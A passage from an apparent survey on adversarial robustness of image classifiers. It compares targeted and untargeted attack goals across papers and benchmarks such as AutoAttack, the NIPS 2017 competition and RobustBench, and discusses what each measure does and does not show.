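The CIFAR-10 gap, by contrast, is somewhat exaggerated. The network was only 80% accurate, and Carlini and Wagner point out that the best-case attack needs no change on images the network already gets wrong. If a fifth of the images contributed zeros to the mean of 0.17, the mean for the others was about 0.21. On ImageNet they avoided this problem by using only images the network had labelled correctly.

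The effect of the target rule depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10, the hardest label required a mean change of 0.019 per pixel value, or slightly less than 5/255, well within the usual budget of 8/255. At that budget, an attacker could probably reach most labels for most images on this undefended network, so all three rules would give high success rates. The rates should differ most when a defence stops the attacker from reaching some labels but not others.

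Carlini and Wagner overstate one result by extending it from causing any error to producing a chosen label. They write that they can give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255, or about 0.004. That matches their mean for the easiest label, but the means for a random label and the hardest label are 0.006 and 0.01, so a typical picture needs a larger change if the attacker wants a particular label. In their introduction they claim only that flipping the lowest bit can cause an incorrect classification, which their figures support.

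The target rule can also hide differences between attacks. The fast gradient sign method is an older attack that changes every pixel value once, by the same amount. With the easiest label as the target, it succeeded on all the ImageNet pictures with a mean change of 0.004, which makes it look as good as Carlini and Wagner's much more complex attack. With random targets, it succeeded on 2% of the pictures, and with the hardest targets on none, even though the program could keep trying larger changes. An experimenter who measured only the untargeted goal would have had little reason to prefer either attack.

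### Aiming at particular labels to find any error

Carlini and colleagues note that an untargeted attack is strictly easier in theory, but that in practice a tester sometimes finds more errors by aiming at each wrong label in turn. This can happen because real attacks search imperfectly, and lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label can take the search in a different direction from raising its confidence in another label.

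Suppose a classifier's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog" and its third is "frog". No permitted change to the picture can make "dog" the first choice, but one can make "frog" the first choice. An untargeted search may use all its steps raising the score for "dog", and then fail. A search aimed at "frog" would succeed, and the error it found would also count under the untargeted goal.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, and they chose targeted searches for two of the four. They also identified a weakness in the loss that most attackers use, called cross-entropy. If a classifier is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of this loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search has no direction to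 follow. A classifier can therefore appear robust merely because its scores are very large. Their replacement for an attack aimed at label t is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Here z_y and z_t are the raw scores of the correct label and the target, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The program searches for the largest value of this quantity. Because the formula divides by a difference between scores, multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the result.

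The expression becomes positive as soon as t scores higher than y. The classifier then no longer gives the correct answer, but a third label might score higher than both. So the search pushes toward t without requiring the classifier to output it. An attacker who needed t would have to add that requirement, as Carlini and Wagner do by comparing the target's score with the highest score among all the other labels.

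Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted versions of two attacks: their variant of projected gradient descent, which adjusts its own step size, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. They ran the untargeted versions five times from random starting points, and the targeted versions once for each of the nine wrong labels that scored highest on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 labels) and ImageNet, the targeted version found more errors in 35 of 36 comparisons for the first attack and 29 of 32 for FAB.

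The improvement varied widely. The targeted version of the first attack reduced measured robust accuracy from 46.0% to 44.3% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 48.4% to 35.9% for another defence. On MNIST, the targeted version did better on only two of nine models with the first attack and on one with FAB.

CIFAR-10 and MNIST each have nine wrong labels per image, so the nine targeted searches covered every possible error. With perfect search, the two versions would have given identical results, so every difference between them comes from searches that missed an error. Running nine searches instead of five may explain some of the advantage on CIFAR-10, but seems unlikely to explain a gap of 12 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the nine targets covered only a small part of the wrong labels, but the targeted version of the first attack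 still lowered the measured accuracy in all four comparisons, by between 1.3 and 4.3 points.

Reducing computation was another reason to use targeted searches. At each step, untargeted FAB must compute how the scores of all K labels respond to changes in the image, which is impractical with many labels. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct label and the target, so the computation per search doesn't grow with K.

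AutoAttack uses targeted searches but measures an untargeted goal. It counts an image as an error if any of its four attacks gives the image any wrong label. The RobustBench leaderboard applies AutoAttack, so its robust accuracies are also for the untargeted goal.

When a methods section mentions a "targeted" attack, the word may refer only to the search technique. A result labeled "untargeted" can also come from targeted attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, the "Untargeted" column contains the easiest of the targeted attacks they tried on each picture. Readers can tell which goal an experiment measured from its definition of success. If any wrong label counts, the result is untargeted, regardless of how the program searched for it.

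### Which kind of attack is "stronger"?

Researchers have disagreed about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner called untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and left them out of their study, apart from the best case. The next year, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they described the targeted goal as more restrictive and again studied only targeted attacks.

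Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, contrasts this view with that of Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. According to Lindqvist, they found targeted attacks to be much weaker than untargeted ones, even in the worst case. The word "even" is misleading, because the worst case is the hardest target, where targeted attacks should succeed least often.

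Kurakin and colleagues reported on Google Brain's 2017 contest, which had separate competitions for targeted attacks, untargeted attacks and defences. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the organisers supplied 5,000 images, set budgets from 4 to 16, and ran the altered images from every attack through every submitted defence. The team that won both attack competitions computed its changes on several existing networks. When the budget is limited and the defences are unfamiliar, an attacker who needs one particular label has more ways to fail than one who will accept any error.

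The two sides use "stronger" in different senses. Carlini and Wagner mean that the targeted goal is harder to achieve, because an attacker who can obtain any label he chooses can also cause an error, but the reverse may not hold. Lindqvist means that untargeted attacks reduce the classifier's accuracy more. With perfect search, both claims follow from T ≤ U. The untargeted goal is easier, so an untargeted attack succeeds at least as often as a targeted one and leaves fewer correct answers. Kawamoto makes both points by calling untargeted attacks "easier to mount, but harder to defend".

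Lindqvist also tested this experimentally. She attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network that labelled 84.3% of unaltered images correctly, and used random targets for the targeted attacks. Projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 10.9% when untargeted and 44.9% when targeted, the order the theory predicts. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced it to 8.5% when untargeted and 84.0% when targeted.

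The last figure is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's own results. Their attack made a similar undefended network assign every image a randomly chosen target label. An image given its target label is misclassified, so an attack this successful should leave accuracy close to zero. Lindqvist also tested a variant that demands more confidence in the wrong label, and its targeted version even raised the accuracy, to 85.7%.

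She gave the program 1,000 steps rather than the 10,000 Carlini and Wagner used, but they had found that 1,000 steps nearly always come close to the best result. Carlini and colleagues warn that if an attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time, the tester is applying it incorrectly. The 84.0% is therefore more likely due to a fault in the set-up of the targeted runs than to a general weakness of targeted attacks.

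Lindqvist used untargeted attacks to evaluate her own defence because of this experiment. A better reason would have been that the attacker in her threat model wants only misclassification. But Croce and Hein's results suggest that even for that goal, she might have found more errors by also running attacks targeted at each wrong label in turn.

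## Which goals image-recognition papers and benchmarks measured

Most published figures on attacks against image classifiers seem to count any wrong label as a success. In *Group-based Robustness* (2023), Lin, Lucas and colleagues judge that most established attacks are untargeted. They cite 16 papers for untargeted attacks and 4 for targeted ones, with 3 papers on both lists. They also cite 33 papers for the usual practice of evaluating models by ordinary accuracy and untargeted robustness, and 3 for measuring targeted robustness. However, these citations support a remark and are not a systematic count of the goals in published evaluations. A search for such a count found none. The works discussed here are a sample of influential papers and current benchmarks, so the proportions among them don't estimate those in the whole literature.

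### A sample from 2013 to 2026

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), the paper that drew attention to adversarial examples in deep networks, used a targeted attack. The attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give it a chosen label t. In the notation above, it minimises ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to c(x′) = t.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced this slow search with the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

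x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here the gradient ∇ₓ L shows how the loss on the correct label y changes with each pixel value. The formula contains no target label, so any wrong label counts as a success.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated this step many times at a smaller size. One version targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, which on ImageNet produces gross errors instead of confusions between similar dog breeds. They mainly reported how many images kept their correct label, so any wrong label counted as a success, even when the attack was meant to produce a particular one.

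Three defences belong in the sample because later work relies on them heavily. Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training against untargeted attacks. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) added layers that filter noise out of a network's internal representation of an image, and tested the result on ImageNet with randomly chosen target labels. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) offered a mathematical guarantee of robustness instead of a test.

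Two studies report both goals: the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, and *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019). The recent evaluations are RobustBench and three works that build on it or try to improve its methods. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attacks. Bunzel's VanillaBench compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement for AutoAttack.

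In this table, "what counted" is the outcome included in the score, and the target rule is how the experimenters chose a target label, if they chose one.

| Work | Images | Type | What counted | Target rule | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | MNIST, ImageNet | Attack | One chosen label | Experimenter's choice | Size of the smallest change found |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Mainly MNIST | Attack | Any wrong label | None | 34.6% success as a baseline in the 2017 competition |
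| Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016 | ImageNet | Attack | Mainly any wrong label | Least likely label, in one version | 20.0% success for a targeted version as a baseline in the 2017 competition |
| NIPS 2017 competition, untargeted attacks | ImageNet-like | Attack | Any wrong label | None | 78.2% success for the winner |
| NIPS 2017 competition, targeted attacks | ImageNet-like | Attack | One given label | Organisers supplied the label | 40.2% success for the winner |
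| NIPS 2017 competition, defences | ImageNet-like | Defence | Any wrong label | Attacks of both kinds | 95.3% correct for the winner |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Defence | Any wrong label | None | 45.8% correct on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
| Xie and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | Defence | Any wrong label | Random | Most robust of eight ImageNet models in the white-box tests of Dong and colleagues |
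| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Certified defence | Any wrong label | None | A guaranteed distance for each image |
| Brendel and colleagues, 2019 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Attack | Both, separately | One given label | Median change of 1.15 for any error and 1.70 for a given one, on Mądry's MNIST network |
| Dong and colleagues, published 2020 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Benchmark | Both, separately | Random | 48.3% correct for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, untargeted |
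| RobustBench | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Benchmark of defences | Any wrong label | High-scoring wrong labels, in two of four attacks | 75.3% correct for the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 |
| AttackBench, 2025 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Benchmark of attacks | Any wrong label | None | Ranking of 102 attacks |
| VanillaBench, 2026 | As RobustBench | Comparison of models | Any wrong label | As RobustBench | Accuracy cost of 186 defended models |
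| Scionis and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Benchmark of both | Any wrong label | Targets only steer the search | Matches or beats AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models, with a limit per pixel |

Only four entries measured whether the attacker obtained a particular label: the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, the competition's targeted track, and the two studies that report both goals. The recent benchmarks all count any error as a success for the attacker.

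### Aiming for one label and counting every error

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, like Xie and colleagues, used attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label but counted any wrong label as an error. For example, if an attack was meant to get a picture of a cat classified as a truck and the classifier labeled it "dog" instead, the mistake still lowered the measured accuracy.

Let H be the share of correctly classified images that end up with any wrong label when the search aims at random targets. T and U are, as before, the average targeted and untargeted success rates under perfect search. Every image that reaches its target also counts as an error, and an untargeted attacker with perfect search finds every image that can be misclassified at all. If the same altered images supply both T and H, then

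T ≤ H ≤ U

A defence's accuracy under random-target attacks therefore tends to overstate its robust accuracy in the usual sense. In Lindqvist's projected gradient descent runs, the gap was 34 percentage points. Accuracy under random-target attacks doesn't give the targeted success rate either, because some errors aren't the ones the attacker wanted.

ImageNet figures from before the common leaderboard are hard to compare with newer ones, because a drop in reported accuracy could come from a weaker model or from testers no longer choosing targets at random.

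### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain's competition for NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference, allows a cleaner comparison between the two goals. Kurakin and colleagues report 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round. The organisers collected new images that fitted ImageNet's labels, so nobody could have tuned a program to them. They released 1,000 images for development and kept secret the 5,000 used in the final.

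An untargeted attack scored a point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images. A targeted attack scored a point only when the defence gave the image the target label that the organisers had supplied. Each attack's final score was its points divided by the number of image-defence pairs. The published raw scores imply 525,000 pairs on each track (105 defences times 5,000 images). The two scores therefore have the same denominator, unlike the two success rates in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues.

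The same team submitted the best untargeted attack, which scored 410,363 points (78.2%), and the best targeted attack, which scored 211,161 points (40.2%). The untargeted score includes errors that the defences would have made on the unaltered images, but these can hardly explain a gap of 38 percentage points, since the weakest untargeted attacks that Kurakin and colleagues list scored below 2%. The team had not seen the defences, and it scored about half as well when its attack had to produce a particular label.

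Kurakin and colleagues also calculated worst-case scores, meaning an attack's success against the defence that resisted it best. The highest for any untargeted attack was 34.1%. Every targeted attack scored zero, so each met at least one defence against which it never produced the target label. "Worst case" here refers to the hardest defence, not to the hardest target label as in Carlini and Wagner's work. Lindqvist evidently meant the same thing when she described the finding that targeted attacks were weaker even in the worst case, and in this sense her "even" is justified.

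The defence scores are harder to interpret because a defence earned a point for each image it labelled correctly, whichever kind of attack had altered the image. A defence that was 80% accurate against untargeted attacks and 98% accurate against targeted ones would have a published score of 89% if it faced equal numbers of each.

The winning defence scored 95.3% on average over the attacks, but only 11.8% against the most damaging one. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, came 24th. Later benchmarks count an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set, so robust accuracy by their definition would be lower still, and no higher than 11.8% for the winner. The competition's averages were a sensible measure of performance against unknown attackers, but they shouldn't be listed next to RobustBench scores.

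### What a certified defence guarantees

Testing a model with attacks can show that it fails on an image, but not that it will always succeed. A certified defence can prove, for a given image, that no change below a certain size alters the model's answer. The share of test images with both a correct answer and such a proof is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

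Randomized smoothing obtains the proof by adding noise. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and has a network label all of them. Its answer is the label that comes up most often. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get this label and p_B the share that get the runner-up. The answer then stays the same as long as the overall length of the attacker's change is below

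R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The program can only estimate the shares from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a high probability that the user chooses in advance.

The formula uses the runner-up because it is the wrong label closest to winning. R guarantees against any error, so it also covers each particular error, by the argument that Kawamoto formalised. It is stricter than necessary for an owner who fears one particular label. By the same reasoning, replacing p_B with label t's share gives a distance, and no change shorter than that distance can make t win.

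Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a cat picture are classified as "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "truck" 1%. The guarantee against any error holds up to a distance of 0.19, while the guarantee against "truck" holds up to 0.65. The image would count as a failure in certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5, even if "truck" were the only error that mattered.

Certificates also protect only the images they cover. Kawamoto observes that robustness against untargeted attacks can be regarded as recall under perturbation, meaning the share of real pandas that the classifier still recognises as pandas. At the company's door, a proof that every photograph of the finance director keeps her label under small changes would ensure that nobody could use such changes to lock her out. It would not rule out a stranger's photograph acquiring her label, so the company would also need certificates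 for photographs of strangers.

Provable defences so far guarantee accuracy only for fairly small changes to an image. Brendel and colleagues list one by Kolter and Wong with a claimed accuracy of 94.2% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They reduced its accuracy to 69.5% with their own attack at a limit of 0.15, which the proof doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues tested a certified model designed for a limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. It labelled 66.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.3% for Mądry's network.

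### Whether defences keep their order when the goal changes

The invented examples in the previous section showed that changing the attacker's goal can reverse a ranking of models. The two studies that report results for both goals give some evidence about whether this happens with real defences.

Brendel and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 images each. Their attack starts from an image that already has the required label, for example a real photograph of the target class. It then moves along the boundary between this label and the others towards the original image, so it approaches the smallest sufficient change from the far side. The same program handles both goals, with a different boundary for each. These are the median changes it needed, by overall length:

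| Model | Images | Any wrong label | One given label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter and Wong's provable defence | MNIST | 1.62 | 2.31 | 1.4 |
| Mądry's adversarial training | MNIST | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| Defensive distillation | MNIST | 1.07 | 2.05 | 1.9 |
| Mądry's adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| Undefended network | ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.09 | 0.51 | 5.7 |

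On MNIST, the ranking of defences depends on the attacker's goal. If any error will do, an attacker must change an image slightly more to fool Mądry's network, one of the most respected defences, than to fool a network trained with defensive distillation. If the attacker needs a given label, Mądry's network can be fooled with a clearly smaller change than distillation requires. Distillation is an older defence that other researchers had already broken. Brendel and colleagues list its accuracy when up to 112 pixels change as 99.06% in the original claim and 3.6% in the best outside test.

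This comparison uses the overall length of the change, but Mądry's MNIST network was built to resist changes limited per pixel. The result also depends on the attack. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, Mądry's network needs larger median changes than distillation, both for any error (3.24 against 1.09) and for a given label (4.79 against 2.09). The reversal appears only with the stronger attack, which found far smaller changes for Mądry's network. A still stronger attack could change the order again.

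Other measures of size give mixed results for the three MNIST models. When the attack minimises the total change in pixel values, the provable defence and distillation swap places, but they are within about 2% of each other for both goals. When it minimises the number of pixels changed, the order stays the same.

The ranking of the two ImageNet models also reverses, but their images differ in size, so the lengths of the changes aren't directly comparable. The ratio between the changes needed for each goal is more informative. Forcing a chosen label on these models required a change three to six times as large as causing any error, compared with less than twice as large on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the gap is wider with more labels.

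In their tests with a per-pixel limit, Brendel and colleagues chose a separate limit for each model and goal so that the best attack would succeed on about half of the images. For Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the limit was 0.03 when any error counted and 0.06 when the attack had to produce a given label. This made it easy to see which attack was better, which was their purpose, but the accuracies can't be used to rank models tested at different limits.

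Dong and colleagues had better data for testing whether the order of defences depends on the attacker's goal, with 16 models, 15 attacks and a random target for every image. However, their tables contain only untargeted results. The targeted results appear as curves in an appendix, and none of the five main findings addresses the question. They do show that other choices, such as how much the attacker can see, change the order. Mądry's network had 48.3% accuracy against a white-box attack, and a defence that adds random noise inside the network had 23.5%. Against an attacker who could see only the model's output scores, Mądry's network had 65.5% and the noisy one had 79.7%.

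One clear reversal among three models on the easiest data set is weak evidence. It shows that the ranking of real defences can change, but not how often it does, or whether it does on larger images at a fixed per-pixel budget.

### RobustBench and VanillaBench in 2026

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so any wrong label counts against a model. Bunzel reported in July 2026 that the leaderboard had 186 defended models in four tracks. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024.

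The bounds from the previous section indicate that these scores provide little information about the targeted goal. The last two columns below are for a hypothetical model with each track's average accuracies, taking AutoAttack's result as exact.

| Track and budget | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average robust accuracy | Untargeted success rate | Possible success rate for random targets |
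|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 39% | 4.3% to 39% |
| CIFAR-10, overall length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 17% | 1.9% to 17% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 52% | 0.5% to 52% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 36% | 0.04% to 36% |

The leaderboard can't show whether an attacker who needs a randomly chosen target label on ImageNet would succeed on about one image in three or one in 2,800. The targeted searches in AutoAttack don't show this either, because any wrong label counts as a success, and Croce and Hein designed one of the searches without requiring the model to output the target label.

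VanillaBench adds to these scores a measure of how much accuracy defended models lose on unaltered images. For each of the 186 models, Bunzel subtracted the accuracy of ordinary models from that of the defended model. Compared with the best ordinary model, the average defended model loses between 7.7 and 29.5 percentage points, depending on the track. Compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, it loses between 3.5 and 17.5 points. The second comparison includes similar designs because Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the 186 models.

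The comparison is meant for organisations deciding whether a defended model is worth its lower accuracy. For them, the attacker's goal matters in weighing both the lost accuracy and the added protection. Every unaltered image that the model mislabels counts against the defence, and protection against any wrong label counts in its favour. A company that needs protection from only a few errors would lose the measured accuracy, but VanillaBench doesn't measure how well the model would protect it from those errors.

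### Current benchmarks of attacks

AttackBench evaluates attack programs rather than the networks they attack. Cinà and colleagues report testing 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and the same limit on computation for each attack. For every network, they plot how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. They combine the best results of all the attacks into a single curve and score each attack by how close it comes to that curve. An attack that matches the combined curve everywhere scores 100%.

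The scores depend heavily on how the attack is coded. One attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Testing with the weaker version would give robust accuracies that are much too high.

AttackBench counts an attack as successful when the model's answer differs from the true label, so its ranking is for testers who want to find any error. The ranking may not hold for testers who want a particular label, since the fast gradient sign method did well in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests only when the target was the easiest label.

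Scionis and colleagues extend this approach from single attacks to combinations. For each image x, their program records d(x), the size of the smallest change with which any attack in the set caused an error. The robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε, so a tester can calculate it for every budget from the same records. They state that some of their searches aim at a chosen label only to guide the program, and that any misclassification it finds counts.

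They object to leaderboards mainly because leaderboards fix the budget. When they varied it, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking for overall length, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking with a per-pixel limit. They therefore propose ranking defences by how far their whole curve falls below the best result any model achieves at each budget.

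The same argument applies to the goal, which they keep fixed. Let d_t(x) be the smallest change that gives image x the wrong label t. The smallest change that causes any error, d(x), is then the smallest of the d_t(x). A tester who recorded every d_t(x) could draw one curve for any error and one for each label that concerns the model's owner. The curves for particular labels would all lie on or above the curve for any error, but two models' curves could cross under one goal even if they never cross under another. This would require nine distances per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, so a tester using ImageNet would have to choose which labels to measure first.

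### ImageNet and face recognition as exceptions

Targeted attacks in this sample are mostly on ImageNet. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio aimed for the least likely label, Xie and colleagues aimed for random labels, and the 2017 competition had a separate track for targeted attacks. ImageNet has separate labels for similar dog breeds, so many untargeted errors on it are trivial, which gave testers a reason to use targeted attacks.

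This exception is limited, because only the competition's targeted track, of these three, scored attackers on whether they obtained the label they aimed for. The others mostly counted correct answers, so a confusion between two breeds would still have counted as an error if the search had produced one. RobustBench's ImageNet track then dropped the random targets too, and newer defences that report AutoAttack results follow its definition.

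Face-recognition researchers distinguish impersonation, a targeted attack in which the system recognises the attacker as a particular other person, from dodging, an untargeted attack in which the system fails to recognise him. Both have obvious uses for someone in front of a camera, so researchers have a practical reason to report them separately.

The distinction is simpler in systems that compare a face with one claimed identity, such as passport gates. These systems answer only match or no match, so each photograph has only one possible wrong label. An impersonator wants the system to accept a stranger, and a person who is dodging wants it to reject a true match. A tester can report both without choosing target labels, as long as he reports the two kinds of error separately.

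## Why untargeted robustness became the default measure, and whether the reasons hold

Researchers seldom argue for counting any wrong label as a success. Most just do it, probably in part because the usual definition of robustness requires it. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, call a network robust at an input x if no change within the budget alters its answer:

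argmaxᵢ f(x)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ f(x + δ)ᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An altered picture violates this condition if the model's answer changes, whatever the new answer is. Adversarial training is also untargeted, because its inner step raises the loss on the correct label without favouring any particular wrong one.

People who design attacks had another incentive to measure untargeted success. An attack computed on one ImageNet network rarely makes another network output the attacker's chosen label, but it often causes some error. According to Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, many papers on such transfer attacks therefore count any error and don't check which errors the attacks caused.

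As an argument, the case for the default draws on five premises:

1. A model that resists every error also resists each chosen error.
2. The defender doesn't know which error the attacker wants.
3. One untargeted attack per image is cheaper than K − 1 targeted ones.
4. A single number lets people compare models.
5. All errors on the test set matter equally.

### Resisting every error

Kawamoto's derivation showed that the first premise is sound. But few real models resist nearly every error, and for the rest, the bounds on the targeted success rate are usually too wide to help much.

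Protection reduces accuracy, which weakens the argument that the untargeted default is normal security caution and at worst gives an owner more protection than he needs. The ImageNet network that Qin and colleagues trained for a budget of 4/255 labelled 72.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the one they trained for 16/255 labelled only 51.2% correctly. An owner whose attacker needs one unlikely label might lose that much accuracy without any benefit.

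### Not knowing the target

Owners often know something about the errors they fear, even if they know nothing about the attacker. The company with the face classifier at its door knows that only an employee's label opens the lock. Someone who publishes a general-purpose image model lacks this knowledge because they can't foresee who will use it or what for.

Knowing nothing about the attacker's target doesn't always justify the untargeted measure. Suppose the attacker wants the same label on every picture, but the defender doesn't know which label. The worst case is then the success rate for whichever label is easiest to obtain across all the pictures. For example, take a classifier with four labels and equally many pictures of each, where an attacker can change label 1 only to 2, 2 only to 3, 3 only to 4, and 4 only to 1. The untargeted success rate is 100%, but an attacker who wants label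 2 everywhere succeeds on only a third of the pictures that don't already have it, and the same is true for every other label. The worst case equals the untargeted rate only if the attacker might want a different label for each picture.

Some robustness tests don't involve an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, so counting any error is the natural choice. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying robustness besides security: to learn how badly a system could behave in unforeseen conditions, and to measure how far machines are from human abilities. They point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. A deliberate search for the worst input might expose it.

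### Cost and comparison

Trying every target takes a lot of computation. Qin and colleagues evaluated their ImageNet networks on only 1,000 images, but they still left out the attack that aims at each label in turn because it could take several days on 50 graphics processors.

Trying every target takes a lot of computation, but targeted attacks can be measured without doing so. Attacking one random target per picture takes about as much computation as an untargeted attack, and its success rate estimates the average over all targets. An owner who fears one particular label also needs only one attack per picture. Finding the success rates for the easiest and hardest targets takes much more computation, because a tester has to attack every label.

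A single untargeted attack can also use too little computation to be reliable. On CIFAR-10, which has few enough labels to target each one, Qin and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, which trains a network so that its loss changes almost linearly near each image. Under an untargeted attack, the adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 55.3% and theirs had 55.0%. When they targeted each label in turn, still counting any misclassification as an error, the figures fell to 49.8% and 52.8%, reversing the order. AutoAttack's use of a limited number of targets is a sensible compromise, but it gives up part of the reduction in computation that made the untargeted measure attractive.

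Defences can be compared on any agreed number, including the success rate for random targets. The untargeted number is easier to agree on because it needs no target rule or shared random draw of targets. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each picture by the most damaging of all the attacks tried. Otherwise a paper may report that defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another, which doesn't establish which defence is better. They add that such scores are comparable only between defences that assume the same threat model, which in their account includes the attacker's goal. A leaderboard meets this condition by fixing one goal for everybody, but its ranking may be wrong for a buyer whose attacker has another goal, as the reversal among the MNIST defences showed.

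### Confusing one dog breed with another

The premise that all errors matter equally is the weakest of the five, and it fails most plainly on ImageNet. Robust accuracy falls by the same amount whether a classifier labels a German shepherd a Doberman or a fire engine.

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They took 19,025 ImageNet pictures that seven different networks all labelled correctly and altered them with two standard attacks, each time using one of the networks. They then collected the 289,244 altered pictures that fooled another network. ImageNet's labels belong to a hierarchy of categories, so the researchers could check how far each wrong label was from the correct one.

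| Original picture | Labels in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected if wrong labels were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 13% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 6% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 2% |
| Cats and their relatives | 13 | 51.3% | 1% |

The last column, calculated from the group sizes, matters because a larger group would catch more errors by chance. Even for the small groups, far more errors stayed within the group than chance would explain. Confusions between two canines alone made up about 16% of all successful attacks in the study. The paper also reports that 71% of the errors fell on one of the five labels that had scored highest for the unaltered picture, though the count it prints comes to 75%.

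These percentages come from transfer attacks with a budget of 38/255, which the researchers chose so that many attacks would transfer. They may not hold at 4/255, or for an attacker who knows the target network's weights. Errors also stayed within their group less often for pictures of man-made objects than for pictures of living things.

Ignoring errors within a group of similar classes wouldn't reliably fix the default measure, because similarity is a poor guide to harm. In an app that identifies snakes for hikers, mistaking a venomous species for a harmless one is the worst possible error, yet it would count as a near miss in the table above. Someone has to decide which errors matter for each system. The premise is more defensible on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where classes such as ship and cat don't overlap.

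### What an attack must show and what a defence must show

The dog-breed objection has different consequences for attacks and for defences. Making a classifier label a Doberman as a German shepherd is fairly easy, so an attack that can produce "fire engine" on demand is much more impressive. But a defence that prevents the "fire engine" label hasn't achieved much if an attacker can still get the Doberman labelled as a German shepherd.

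Athalye and colleagues used random targets when they evaluated their own attacks on ImageNet defences. In one version of their paper, they wrote that producing targeted examples is strictly harder and that they believed it was also "a more meaningful metric, especially for this dataset". In the final version, they limited this to evaluating attacks and added that the harder task for a defender is to argue for robustness against untargeted attacks. Untargeted robustness is therefore the stronger claim for a defence, even though targeted success is the stronger claim for an attack.

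They also describe a related asymmetry: an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

### Adversarial logit pairing

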